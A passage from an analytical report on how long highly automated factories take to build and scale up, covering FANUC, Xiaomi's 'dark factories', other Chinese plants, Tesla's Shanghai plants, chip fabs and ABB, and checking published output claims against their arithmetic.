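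The separate stages of setting up a plant are clearest at Mibu, north of Tokyo. FANUC planned to finish four buildings there, with 254,000 square metres of floor space, about 19 months after buying the first part of the land. It allowed another six months before partial production, presumably mostly for installing and commissioning equipment. The first phase was to cost about 100 billion yen. Seisanzai Japan's *FANUC opens new laser plant in Mibu* (2017) reports that by late 2017 the site had six buildings and was making controls and motors. Even though FANUC makes its own robots and has decades of practice in automation, it expected to need about two years from buying land to the first output.

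The laser plant on the same site opened with a quarter of its eventual capacity, and FANUC expected to take two or three years to add the rest. FANUC gave no reason, though it may have been adding equipment as orders came in. Whatever the reason, a plant's opening date is a poor guide to when it reaches full capacity.

The new robot plant was the fastest large expansion. Robotics & Automation News' *Fanuc marks production of 500,000th industrial robot* gives 16 months from announcement to planned opening, for an 83% rise in capacity. At that rate, a company would double its capacity in about a year and a half, faster than in the 1980 plan. But planning must have begun before the announcement, and by Binder's figures most factories take one to two years to build, so 16 months is within the normal range. To supply parts for the new capacity, FANUC opened a 40,000-square-metre machining plant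 at Tsukuba in September 2018, with a conveyor to the robot factory next door. A typical robot arm has six joints, each with its own motor, so building 11,000 robots a month takes about 66,000 servo motors, slightly more than the first phase of Mibu could make.

Recent projects look no quicker. FANUC (2026) allows about 20 months for the $90 million Michigan building, which will provide "production-ready" space, but does not commit to filling it with robot lines. The company says it has invested nearly $300 million in new American facilities since 2019 and created more than 700 jobs. In Japan, it brought the machining of motor parts together in one automated plant in 2024. *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* attributes the plant's higher capacity to newer equipment, a cell for large parts and a new line of machining centres.

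### Capacity without customers

FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month when it completed its 750,000th and had the capacity to make 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Its plants were therefore running at 73% of capacity during a strong recovery from the pandemic. Average output over the preceding years appears to have been lower. FANUC built its 500,000th robot in 2017 and, judging by the pandemic recovery, its 750,000th around 2021. That is 250,000 robots in three and a half to four years, or 5,200 to 6,000 a month. The old capacity of 6,000 a month would have just about covered that average, but not the busiest months.

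For most of this period FANUC had no reason to expand as fast as it could, so the slow doubling of its capacity doesn't measure how fast it could have grown. Demand fell in the mid-1980s, the early 1990s, the late 1990s, the early 2000s and the first part of the pandemic. Total sales rose from 330 billion yen in the year to March 2005 to 858 billion in the year to March 2026, doubling about every 15 years. The bootstrapping loop failed for lack of demand rather than lack of robots, because cheaper robots attracted more buyers far too slowly to support a doubling every 2.4 years.

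FANUC told investors in 2026 that it had expanded robot capacity because of past periods of long delivery times. Those periods would be the best evidence of how quickly its plants can grow when deliveries fall behind, but FANUC has published no month-by-month account of them.

### The surge of 2026

As late as October 2025, FANUC expected orders for controls and machine tools to stay roughly flat. It forecast higher profits mainly because its factories would be busier, according to *Q&A Summary of the Telephone Conference on Financial Results* (2025), so it evidently had spare capacity. Its capital investment had also fallen, from 53 billion yen in financial year 2022 to 22 billion in 2025.

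Then orders jumped. In April to June 2026 they reached 281.9 billion yen, which Chiang (2026), in *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook*, calls a record. FANUC's *Financial Results for the Three Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) break them down by division, with changes from a year earlier:

| Division | Orders (billion yen) | Change | Sales (billion yen) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and motors | 90.2 | +63.8% | 57.4 | +15.5% |
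| Robots | 97.9 | +8.1% | 96.1 | +18.7% |
| Machine tools and moulding machines | 57.6 | +98.3% | 41.7 | +22.8% |
| Service | 36.3 | +16.2% | 35.9 | +13.0% |
| Total | 281.9 | +36.9% | 231.0 | +17.7% |

Orders exceeded sales by about 51 billion yen. Controls and motors accounted for 33 billion of the difference and robots for less than two billion, so the robot plants were keeping up with their orders. The 8.1% rise in robot orders overstates the growth in demand, because the yen had lost about 9% against the dollar and FANUC sells 40% of its robots in the Americas. The boom was mostly in equipment for other companies' machines. FANUC attributes it to spending on chips for data centres, electronics, electric cars and parts for humanoid robots in China, and to strong demand in India, Taiwan and Korea.

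In a conference call on 31 July, FANUC (2026) attributed part of the gap between orders and sales to slower component deliveries. Semiconductors, other electronic parts and mechanical parts were all in short supply, and FANUC was looking for substitutes and for second and third suppliers. Its deliveries to China had slowed, and some customers there had bought from competitors instead. The orders probably also overstate demand, since customers order earlier when they expect to wait.

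FANUC said in the same call that it had spare capacity to make more robots. More automation or longer hours would not have closed the gap, because components were missing. The company thought it was about time to invest again in production of controls and motors. It planned to add equipment to existing buildings first, and mentioned new buildings, on land it already owns, only as an option if AI-controlled robots raise demand beyond its forecast.

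The shortage also limited what FANUC earned from the boom. It raised its forecast for the year's sales by 4.2% but for operating profit by only 2.7%, citing rising component costs and American tariffs among the reasons. Even so, net profit for April to September was 112.6 billion yen, according to dpa-AFX's *Fanuc Corporation Announces Increase In H1 Bottom Line* (2026), about 41% more than a year earlier. In November, Grimm's *Fanuc liefert, die Börse zögert* (2026) reported record sales, full order books and another clearly higher forecast. Across the Japanese robot industry, orders also grew faster than production in July to September, by 36.1% compared with 8.2%, according to the Japan Robot Association.

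## Chinese dark factories: output, staffing and dates

FANUC often had too few customers to expand as fast as it could, but when Xiaomi started selling electric cars in 2024, buyers faced waits of up to 36 weeks, according to CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi to add a second shift in June* (2024). Xiaomi's car plant is therefore a better test of how quickly a highly automated factory can start and grow when customers are waiting. Xiaomi's plants are also the best documented of those that companies and journalists call dark factories. For most of the others, even the groundbreaking date is missing.

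| Plant | Construction began | First products for sale | Planned rate of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi phones, Beijing | July 2021 | July 2024 | Due by end of 2024, date reached not public |
| Xiaomi cars, Beijing | April 2022 | April 2024 | Reached by October 2024 |
| Xiaomi air conditioners, Wuhan | November 2024 | October 2025 | — |
| Chang'an cars, Chongqing | — | Opened 2024 | — |
| Geely cars, Xi'an | — | — | — |
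| TCL air conditioners, Guangzhou | — | — | About half expected in 2026 |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Conversion, programme began 2021 | — | — |

A dash means that accounts of the plant give no date.

### Xiaomi's phone plant

When Xiaomi began mass production at its phone plant in Changping, a district of Beijing, New Atlas reported that no humans worked on the lines and that the factory was 100% automated. A year later, *No lights, no workers* (Bao Lam, 2025) described it as running without any human presence. In a video that both articles quote, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, had claimed only that "100% of the key processes are automated", and he did not list those processes.

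Later accounts report people working in the factory. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025), a report for the Malaysian news agency Bernama, gives an automation rate of 81%. Machines place components on circuit boards, load the boards into test equipment 40 at a time, attach the back covers, and check cameras, antennas and water resistance. People load components into the placement machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment (Huy Duc, 2026, *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*). They also clean camera lenses under a microscope (Schmidt, *Factory visit at Xiaomi*). A phone goes through more than 200 steps. If the 81% is a share of steps, people still do or help with about 40 of them.

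Schmidt also gives the most useful staffing figures:

| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 450 | 220 |
| Length | 600 metres | 310 metres |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Phones per hour for each employee | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Output per employee is about four times as high. Half of that improvement comes from a smaller crew and half from a faster line. If each of the plant's 11 lines had a crew of 220, Xiaomi would need about 2,400 people there. That total may include several shifts and staff who work away from the line, but it is hard to reconcile with an empty building.

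These were not independent inspections. Xiaomi invited Schmidt, banned photography and supplied the pictures, and it showed the plant to Chiang shortly before a phone launch. It also supplied the conventional line for comparison, which may perform worse than most. But a company that wants to look fully automated has no reason to exaggerate its headcount, so the figure of 220 employees is more believable than the claim of no humans at all.

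Construction of the second phase of Xiaomi's smart factory in Changping, Beijing, began on 14 July 2021 (CnTechPost, *Xiaomi smart factory Phase II construction began*, 2021). Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, expected production to start in late 2023 (TechNode, *Xiaomi to open new fully automated smart factory in 2023*, 2022). Builders topped out the main structure in February 2023, and Xiaomi had installed and tested a first production line, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi's Smart Factory in Changping, Beijing Is Completed and Operational*. The district government announced in February 2024 that the plant was in operation (China Daily, *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing*, 2024). Mass production began in July 2024, and the factory cost 2.4 billion yuan, or about $330 million (Shi, *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*, 2024).

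Three years passed between groundbreaking and mass production, including 17 months after the structure was up. Xiaomi may have lost time by designing most of the machines itself, since new machines need more testing than ones a supplier has sold before. It may also have been waiting for a product, because the plant's first phones were two folding models that went on sale the same month. Xiaomi planned to have every line running by the end of 2024. Huy Duc describes all 11 lines as running in January 2026, but none of these accounts gives the date the plant reached its planned output or the number of phones it has made.

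### One phone per second

The Changping plant has a stated capacity of ten million phones a year. Many articles say it makes one every second, but at that rate it would make about 31.5 million a year if it never stopped.

Zhang (2020) reports in *Lei Jun* that, before this plant existed, Lei had already promised 60 phones a minute from Xiaomi's earlier factory in Yizhuang, in the south of Beijing. That factory was designed to make only one million phones a year, which would take less than 12 days at the promised speed. Xiaomi later explained that it was a trial plant and not meant for mass production.

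Other writers got the figure of one phone per second through faulty arithmetic. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* converts ten million phones a year to an average of one per second. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* correctly calculates one every 3.15 seconds and calls the one-per-second claim an exaggeration. In October 2026, ChinaTechNews' *'So much to learn from China!'* still printed both one phone per second and ten million a year.

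The figure of six seconds from the press visits causes a different problem. Chiang treats it as the average for the whole plant, while Schmidt's 600 phones an hour is the speed of one line. The difference is large:

| Rate | Seconds per phone | Phones a year without stopping |
|---|---|---|
| The popular claim | 1 | 31.5 million |
| Daily maximum of 30,000, from Shi | 2.9 | 11 million |
| Stated annual capacity | 3.2 | 10 million |
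| One line at 600 an hour | 6 | 5.3 million |
| Eleven lines at 600 an hour | 0.55 | 57.8 million |

The daily maximum and the annual capacity are consistent if the plant stops for about a month a year. The line speed seems too high to match them, because two lines running around the clock at 600 phones an hour could make ten million a year, and 11 lines would need to run only 29 hours a week. Xiaomi probably showed its visitors an unusually fast line, or quoted a top speed that the lines seldom sustain. The plant may make one phone per second for short periods, since six such lines running together would reach that rate, but this is about three times the average rate implied by the annual capacity.

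Changing models also uses up production time. Xiaomi says it can convert a line in ten hours instead of a week. If the line would otherwise run around the clock, each change gains up to six and a half days of production. The gain comes from modular equipment rather than the absence of operators. It could matter a good deal for a company that replaces its phones every year.

### Xiaomi's car plant

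Xiaomi's car plant, in the south of Beijing, has more than 700 robots. They work around the clock and fully automate key processes such as large-scale die casting, according to *Xiaomi revolutionizes production with 76-sec car roll out* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2025). But the plant ran for eight hours a day when it began delivering cars in the spring of 2024.

Construction of the first phase of Xiaomi's Beijing car factory began in April 2022 and ended in June 2023 (CarNewsChina, *Construction of Xiaomi's second phase car factory has begun*, 2024). AutoUA reported test production from August 2023, at 50 cars a week. That month Xiaomi started looking for more than 100 operators and repairers for its paint, welding and battery shops (CarNewsChina, *Xiaomi started recruitment for its Beijing plant, HR contractor says*, 2023). Hiring overlapped with commissioning, so it probably caused no delay. Deliveries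 began on 3 April 2024, two years after construction started.

The plant thus took a year less to get from groundbreaking to its first customers than the phone plant took to get from groundbreaking to mass production. Its site, at 720,000 square metres, was nearly nine times as large, and people did more of the work on its line. The more heavily automated plant was therefore not quicker, but the two plants' products are too different to tell from this comparison whether automation slows a project down.

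The planned output of the first phase was 150,000 cars a year, or 12,500 a month. Monthly deliveries passed that level within about six months:

| Month | Cars | Change at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 8,646 | One eight-hour shift |
| June 2024 | Over 10,000 | Second shift begins |
| October 2024 | Over 20,000 | |
| November 2024 | 23,156 | |
| September 2025 | 40,023 | Second phase running |
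| October 2025 | 48,654 | |
| November 2025 | 46,249 | |
| August 2026 | Over 30,000 | |
| October 2026 | Over 50,000 | |
| November 2026 | Over 50,000 | |

The figures for November 2024, October 2025 and November 2025 are retail sales from ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Auto Retail Hits 46,249 in Nov, YU7 Leads with 33,729 Units* (2025). They may differ slightly from Xiaomi's own count of deliveries.

#### The second shift

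The arithmetic of the second shift is simple. At one car every 76 seconds, a line makes about 47 an hour. Over 26 working days of eight hours, that is about 9,900 cars a month, which fits the capacity of fewer than 10,000 that a source described to Fortune (2024). Sixteen hours a day would give 19,700, close to the 20,000 that CarNewsChina reported as the goal. (Lei also gave a speed of 40 cars an hour, but that is one every 90 seconds, not 76.)

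Deliveries rose gradually, from 8,646 in May, according to CnEVPost's *Xiaomi SU7 deliveries exceed 20000* (2024), to just over 10,000 in June, and first passed 20,000 in October. The plant needed more parts to use the extra hours, and Xiaomi had raised its orders from some suppliers by 80%. Its head of public relations also complained of too few delivery centres. Engineers had modified the equipment over the May holiday as well, so the second shift does not explain the whole increase. Still, hours doubled and deliveries rose to 2.3 times their May level, which is close enough to suggest that the longer hours accounted for most of the increase.

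TechNode's *Xiaomi reportedly boosts production of electric vehicles to meet demand* (2024) gives a later date for the second shift, reporting in November 2024 that Xiaomi had just added it to make 24,000 cars a month. The June date has better support. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, announced it on an earnings call in May (Gasgoo's *Xiaomi EV aims to deliver 120000 vehicles in 2024*, 2024), and Gasgoo's *Xiaomi EV delivers over 10,000 SU7 cars in June 2024* (2024) confirms that the plant ran two shifts that month. At 76 seconds per car, making 24,000 a month takes about 19.5 hours a day, so TechNode may have described longer shifts rather than the first use of a second one.

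Xiaomi raised output here by hiring workers for a second shift, whom a dark factory would not need. It began recruiting them in early April, about two months before the shift started. If the line had needed no operators, Xiaomi could have run it 16 hours a day from the first day and gained at most those two months. Even then, its suppliers would have had to deliver nearly twice as many parts in April.

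#### The second phase

Builders had laid part of the foundations for a second phase by September 2024, and Xiaomi expected to finish construction in June 2025. TechNode's *Xiaomi secures land to expand EV manufacturing plant in Beijing* (2025) puts the combined capacity of both phases at 300,000 cars a year. Xiaomi again hired in large numbers. EVMagz describes a campaign to hire general workers, operators and truck drivers for two 11-hour shifts, at 230 yuan ($32) a day.

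The second phase must have been in production by September 2025. Xiaomi delivered 40,023 cars that month, and the first phase could have made only about 34,000 at 76 seconds each, even running nonstop. In October Xiaomi sold 48,654, nearly twice the stated capacity of 25,000 a month. Long hours explain the difference. If each phase makes a car every 76 seconds and runs 22 hours a day for 26 days, the two produce about 54,000. The stated capacity evidently assumes a much shorter working week, and Xiaomi exceeded it by keeping operators on the floor for almost the whole day.

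The rise in output over the first 15 months was fast for any car company. Xiaomi took 230 days to deliver its first 100,000 cars and 232 days to deliver the next 200,000, according to Global China EV's *Xiaomi delivers 40k EVs for 3rd month in a row* (2025). Growth then stopped for a while. AsiaOne's *Xiaomi's October EV deliveries top 50k, hit 2026 monthly high* (2026) gives about 336,000 deliveries for the first ten months of 2026. At least 120,000 of them came in August, September and October, so the first seven months averaged no more than 31,000 a month, well below the rate the plant had already reached the previous autumn.

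Sia (2026) reports in *Xiaomi Auto's Monthly Deliveries Exceed 50,000 Units for Second Consecutive Month* that deliveries passed 50,000 again in November. Unless the November figure was far above 50,000, Xiaomi would need to deliver more than 160,000 cars in December to meet its target of 550,000 for the year, so it will almost certainly miss the target.

### Chang'an and Geely

Sources make bigger claims about the other two car plants but give fewer details. Grant-Chapman and colleagues write that Chang'an's factory in Chongqing, in south-western China, opened in 2024 as Asia's largest dark factory. They write that it has more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and makes cars for 20% less than traditional methods. They don't say which costs the comparison includes or how many people work at the plant, and they give no dates for groundbreaking or planned output.

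At one car every 60 seconds, the plant would make about 526,000 cars a year if it never stopped. This is a calculated maximum for one line at that speed, not Chang'an's reported output. The number of machines does not explain the speed. Chang'an has nearly three times as many robots and vehicles as Xiaomi has robots, but its cycle is only 21% shorter. The two companies may be counting different equipment.

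Xinhua's short video item *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) describes round-the-clock production at Geely's plant in Xi'an and a capacity of up to 300,000 cars a year, or one every 105 seconds. It gives no staffing figures, costs or dates. A line as fast as Chang'an's could make that many cars a year running 96 hours a week, so the capacity figure is not evidence that the plant runs through the night.

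Even admirers of these plants accept that people still work in them. Naked Capitalism's *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* criticizes the British magazine for ignoring China's lead, but concedes that China does not yet have a dark factory for cars. It cites the many car parts that companies make without operators, and an Automotive News Europe forecast that fully dark car plants will exist by 2030. Because the article argues that China is far ahead, its concession is some evidence against the "lights-out" label in Xinhua's title.

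### Air conditioners in Guangzhou and Wuhan

The electronics company TCL makes air conditioners at an industrial park in Guangzhou. The first phase cost nearly two billion yuan (about $294 million) and has ten production lines and three "lights-out" factories, according to Yan 闫 (2026) in *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China*, a report for Xinhua. Software connected to 32,000 sensors helps run the site. Infrared sensors check for refrigerant leaks, and cameras under special lighting inspect the finish. TCL describes the assembly line as unmanned but does not say how many people work in the park in total.

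TCL expected the plant to make about four million units in 2026, half its designed capacity of eight million a year. Without an opening date, there is no way to tell whether the plant was ramping up normally or was short of orders.

The seven-second cycle mentioned earlier is from this site, and it is also ambiguous. Ten lines each finishing a unit every seven seconds could make 45 million units a year. The site makes four million, or one every 7.9 seconds, so the figure may describe the whole site's present output rather than the speed of a single line. TCL says new bases in Thailand and Pakistan will copy the Guangzhou model. Their dates would allow a comparison like the one between FANUC's sheet-metal buildings.

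Xiaomi's own air-conditioner plant, in the central city of Wuhan, has much better dates. Xiaomi calls it a smart factory rather than a dark one. Peng (2025), in *Xiaomi's Wuhan smart appliance factory begins production after 14-month build*, gives the sequence:

1. Xiaomi signed the contract about 14 months before production began.
2. Construction started in November 2024, and builders topped out the structure within two months.
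3. Equipment installation started after six months.
4. Production started after 11 months, in October 2025.

That is nearly half the industry's average construction time, according to Xiaomi. It left about five months to install and commission the equipment. The two months for the structure is the most striking number, but it reflects the speed of construction crews, not of robots on the production line. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which employs thousands of operators, went up about as quickly.

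China Daily reports that a plant in Wuhan makes one air conditioner every 6.5 seconds and has a peak capacity of seven million a year, with a planned investment of more than 2.5 billion yuan. A single line running nonstop at that speed could make only 4.9 million a year, so the plant must have more than one line or be able to run faster.

### Converted workshops

Shenyang Machine Tool converted three workshops inside an existing factory, so the project provides no evidence of how long it takes to build a new dark factory. However, a converted plant can be compared with the same plant before the change.

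The manager of a lathe section told Wu and Hong that production efficiency had risen by 50%, which could mean output per worker, per machine or per day. A third shift could explain all of a 50% rise in daily output, as the Yamazaki example showed. If the figure is output per worker, the gain is surprisingly small for a workshop that now runs with almost nobody in it. Software that manages energy and lighting has cut the workshop's monthly energy use by about 15%. No account says when each workshop first ran without operators, so outsiders cannot tell how long a conversion took.

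Gree, another maker of air conditioners, upgraded a plant in Zhuhai, near Macau. Yan writes that a 480-metre line for outdoor units now needs 20 people instead of more than 70, with 80% of the work automated. Bao Lam reports that Gree's Gaolan plant, also in Zhuhai, raised production efficiency by 86%. That figure can't be the gain in output per worker on the 480-metre line, because cutting a crew from 70 to 20 with no change in output would raise output per worker by 250%.

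Bao Lam also mentions Changying Precision Technology, which replaced 90% of its workforce with automated systems, and a round-the-clock engine workshop that the AI company Megvii runs in Zhejiang Province. Bao Lam doesn't give before-and-after output figures for either example.

### Why counts of smart factories mislead

China's government grades smart factories by how far they have adopted digital and automated production. Wu and Hong give the totals in their report on dark factories, which makes the two easy to confuse:

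| Grade | Factories by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic | More than 56,000 |
| Advanced | More than 9,000 |
| Excellent | More than 500 |
| Leading | 15 |

A factory can be smart in this sense and still have a full crew on every shift. It might connect its machines to a network, schedule orders by software and use cameras to find defects while people still do the assembly. The grades don't measure how long any line runs unattended. Adding up the number of plants in each grade may also overstate the total, because a plant that rises to a higher grade may still be counted in a lower one.

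The supply of robots gives a rough check on how many factories could be like Chang'an's, which has 2,000 machines. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. That would be enough for fewer than 150 plants of that kind. Smaller dark factories need far fewer robots, but most of the 56,000 basic smart factories can't be anything like Chang'an's. Across all Chinese factories, Grant-Chapman and colleagues count 166 robots per 10,000 workers, or one for every 60. Bao Lam's figure of 470, which probably uses a different estimate of the workforce, is still only one robot for every 21 workers.

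Even the robot numbers may be too high. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese companies have reason to exaggerate how many robots they buy, because local governments subsidise the purchases. In 2014, for example, Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of locally made robots.

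## What sets the time to build a factory

Xiaomi's three plants make products too different for a comparison to show whether automation speeds up or slows construction. A fair test would compare two plants that make the same product in the same country, one with operators and one without. No company appears to have published dates for such a pair, so the evidence has to come from the general causes of construction delays and from a few heavily automated plants with known dates.

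### Ordinary factories

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and usually ten to twelve months. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville switched from combustion-engine cars to electric ones in eight to ten months. A refit also needs new production equipment, so most of the extra year or more that a new Western factory takes must go into the site and the building.

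Older research gives similar figures. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, collected listed companies' announcements from newspapers and trade journals and found that new plants took around two years in most industries. US Census Bureau figures show that manufacturing projects of $10 million or more took an average of about 20 months to complete. In India, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) found a median of two and a half years and an average of three and a half in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, an IMF working paper, though their data also cover canals and airport terminals. Industry explains only 30% of the variation in their data, so build times can vary widely between companies in the same industry.

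### Tesla's car plant in Shanghai

Denain and Rivière consider Tesla's Shanghai plant one of the better guides to how fast a robot factory could go up.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | City government approves the agreement to build |
| October 2018 | Tesla leases 86 hectares; environmental consultation opens |
| December 2018 | Crews put up fences and site offices |
| 7 January 2019 | Groundbreaking ceremony |
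| August 2019 | Assembly building nearly complete, line equipment going in |
| 16 September 2019 | Tesla receives an acceptance certificate |
| October 2019 | First power line opens; trial production under way |
| 30 December 2019 | First 15 cars go to Tesla employees |

Most of the early dates come from *Gigafactory Shanghai*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article on iiab.live. *Gigafactory 3 Receives Another Comprehensive Acceptance Certificate* (Ruffo, 2019) reports the certificate. Wccftech's *Tesla has Commenced Model 3 Deliveries From its Shanghai Gigafactory* reports the first deliveries and puts them 357 days after the start of construction.

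Articles about Tesla's Shanghai plant often say it took 168 days to build. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* traces the number to Xinhua and says it counts working days from the permits to the electricity connection. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) gives nearly the same end point, the final electrical work, while Caixin Global (2021) applies the number to the building alone. Bloomberg Businessweek converts it to about six months, which is right only if crews worked six or seven days a week, since 168 working days at five days a week is nearly eight months. The count also leaves out the negotiations before the permits and everything Tesla did after the electricity was connected.

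On 23 October, nine and a half months after the ceremony, Tesla announced that it was making trial cars. That fits Tesla (2019), which says the company built the plant in ten months. Denain and Rivière count eight months, slightly less than these dates suggest. The site was still incomplete, and Tesla did not expect to finish the facilities for motors, seats and powertrains until March 2020. The project took about a year and a half from the city's approval to the first deliveries.

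Several things sped up the construction of Tesla's Shanghai factory. Builders worked around the clock, according to TechYes (2019). *Giga Shanghai*, a later version of the encyclopaedia article, reports that the public environmental consultation ran for only ten working days and that Chinese banks had lent Tesla $1.4 billion by late 2019. That is 70% of the $2 billion that PMI gives as the project's cost. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the speed of the land purchase and the loans suggested strong support from Beijing. Tesla also started making trial cars before it had its final manufacturing licence, according to Good Morning America.

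Other builders in the area had access to the same labour market and suppliers, but they needed at least 17 months for comparable structures, according to a second-hand report in InsideEVs. If that is roughly right, Tesla's advantage came mostly from money, official priority and night shifts, rather than simply from building in China.

Automation is an unlikely explanation. Tesla did not present the plant as a dark factory, and thousands of operators went to work there. No published figure gives the share of the work machines did when it opened. Tesla said each unit of capacity cost about 65% less to build than at its American Model 3 operations. Cheaper land, construction and equipment could account for some of the saving, but such a low cost would be surprising in a plant with far more automation.

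Tesla later did it again with a battery plant in the same district. Crews broke ground on 23 May 2024 and expected to finish in seven months, according to the Lin-gang Special Area, which administers the district. The first battery unit went into production on 11 February 2025, less than nine months after groundbreaking (Shanghai government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025)). But approvals had already taken about five months, even under the district's simplified process. Tesla had been using that process since December 2023 and received its construction permit only around May, according to Shanghai government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024).

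These two plants and Xiaomi's air-conditioner plant in Wuhan each took 8.5 to 11 months from groundbreaking to first production. Denain and Rivière's best case is six to nine months, and these plants support the upper end of that range better than the lower end.

### Chip plants

Automation inside a factory does not necessarily make the factory quicker to build. Chip plants, known as fabs, take far longer to build than Tesla's plants in Shanghai did, even though few industries have automated the movement of materials as completely. In a fab, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers from machine to machine, day and night.

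The best data come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was shortest in Japan, at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654, China at 701, the Americas at 736 and South-East Asia at 781.

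Wafer processing became more automated over those 30 years, as VerWey notes, but construction did not generally speed up. In the United States, the average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642. China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the country was building more fabs than ever. Fabs also became more complex, which may hide some benefit from automation. But automation cannot explain why the American average rose by 38% and the Taiwanese one by only 5%, because companies in both countries buy much the same equipment.

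VerWey blames American permitting for part of the difference. But the data start with construction, so permits that a company must obtain beforehand cannot account for the 276 days by which the United States trailed Taiwan in the 2010s. Estimates from Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, separate the two stages. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives them in months:

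| Region | Before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Permits and design take up the first stage and can continue for six to eight months after construction begins. The American total is 19 months longer than the Taiwanese one, and 11 of those months come after construction has begun. The 11-month difference is close to VerWey's gap of 276 days, or about nine months. Exyte's construction times are shorter than VerWey's in both countries, probably because Exyte stops counting earlier or describes well-run projects.

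### The same company in Taiwan and Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, allows a closer comparison because it builds similar plants in Taiwan and the United States. It needs about two years to build one in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. Its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years. Construction began in about 2021, and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) dates high-volume production to late 2024. The Tom's Hardware article gives around five years from groundbreaking to production, but that matches these dates only if the count starts with the announcement in 2020.

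The main shortage was of workers to build and equip the plant. In 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could not find enough skilled workers to get the plant ready and might fly some in from Taiwan (Gordon 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). A TSMC executive later spoke of a "painful learning curve" in finding reliable local contractors.

TSMC's earlier experience has helped with its second Arizona fab less than the company hoped. The fab was already under construction in December 2022, when TSMC (2022) expected production in 2026. Builders completed the structure in 2025, but the company scheduled the first machines for the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year later, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC now aims for volume production in the second half of 2027.

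Some of that wait was TSMC's own choice. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that the company had planned production for 2028 and brought it forward after American customers asked for chips sooner. TSMC can only bring it forward so far, because ASML and Applied Materials, two of the largest toolmakers, have long backlogs of orders.

TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in the spring of 2025, according to Evertiq (2025), and plans to move machines in from September 2027. That gap of more than two years is longer than TSMC usually takes to complete an entire fab in Taiwan. When construction began, TSMC's managers already had four years of experience in Arizona and knew which contractors to hire.

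### ABB's robot factory

The Swiss engineering company ABB planned a factory in Shanghai where robots would make robots, as at FANUC's. It announced the project in October 2018 and began construction on 12 September 2019 (Revill, *ABB begins construction of new robotics factory in Shanghai*). ABB expected to open the plant in early 2021. The $150 million project covers 67,000 square metres, including a research centre.

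ABB officially opened its Shanghai factory on 2 December 2022, according to Xinhua's *ABB's largest robotics factory starts operation in Shanghai* (2022). This was almost 39 months after groundbreaking, instead of about 17. Tesla had started building in the same city eight months before ABB, on a much larger site, and delivered its first cars within a year.

ABB gave no reason for the delay in its opening announcement. The pandemic is a likely cause, but the plant was already about a year late when Shanghai began its long lockdown in the spring of 2022. The new factory replaced an existing one in the city, so ABB could keep making robots during construction and had less reason to hurry than Tesla, which had no other plant in China. Some production may also have begun before the opening ceremony.

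Even without the delay, ABB's schedule was slow by Chinese standards. The company planned for about 17 months, five more than the upper end of Denain and Rivière's usual range. ABB called the finished plant fully automated, but the design had people and robots working side by side. The project is weak evidence that automation slows construction, because ABB could have had other reasons for its schedule, but it does not support the idea that robot-run factories are built faster.

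### Where the time goes

A factory needs permits first, and some large American projects need 12 to 18 months for air-quality permits alone, according to VerWey. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites the same range for larger fabs. Full federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years across 1,276 projects of all kinds. A factory needs such a review only if the federal government is closely enough involved, and Congress has since exempted certain fabs. Permits can also slow changes at existing plants. In Oregon, Intel saved hundreds of business days with a flexible permit that let it make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without a new approval each time. These rules cover emissions, water and chemicals, and removing the operators from a plant barely reduces any of the three.

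Preparing the site and its utilities also takes time. According to VerWey, a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and can consume as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. It also needs ground with very little vibration, away from motorways and railways. Tesla's car plant, though much simpler than a fab, still needed a new transmission line. Singapore saves companies time by preparing industrial estates in advance, with roads, power, bulk gas and finished buildings.

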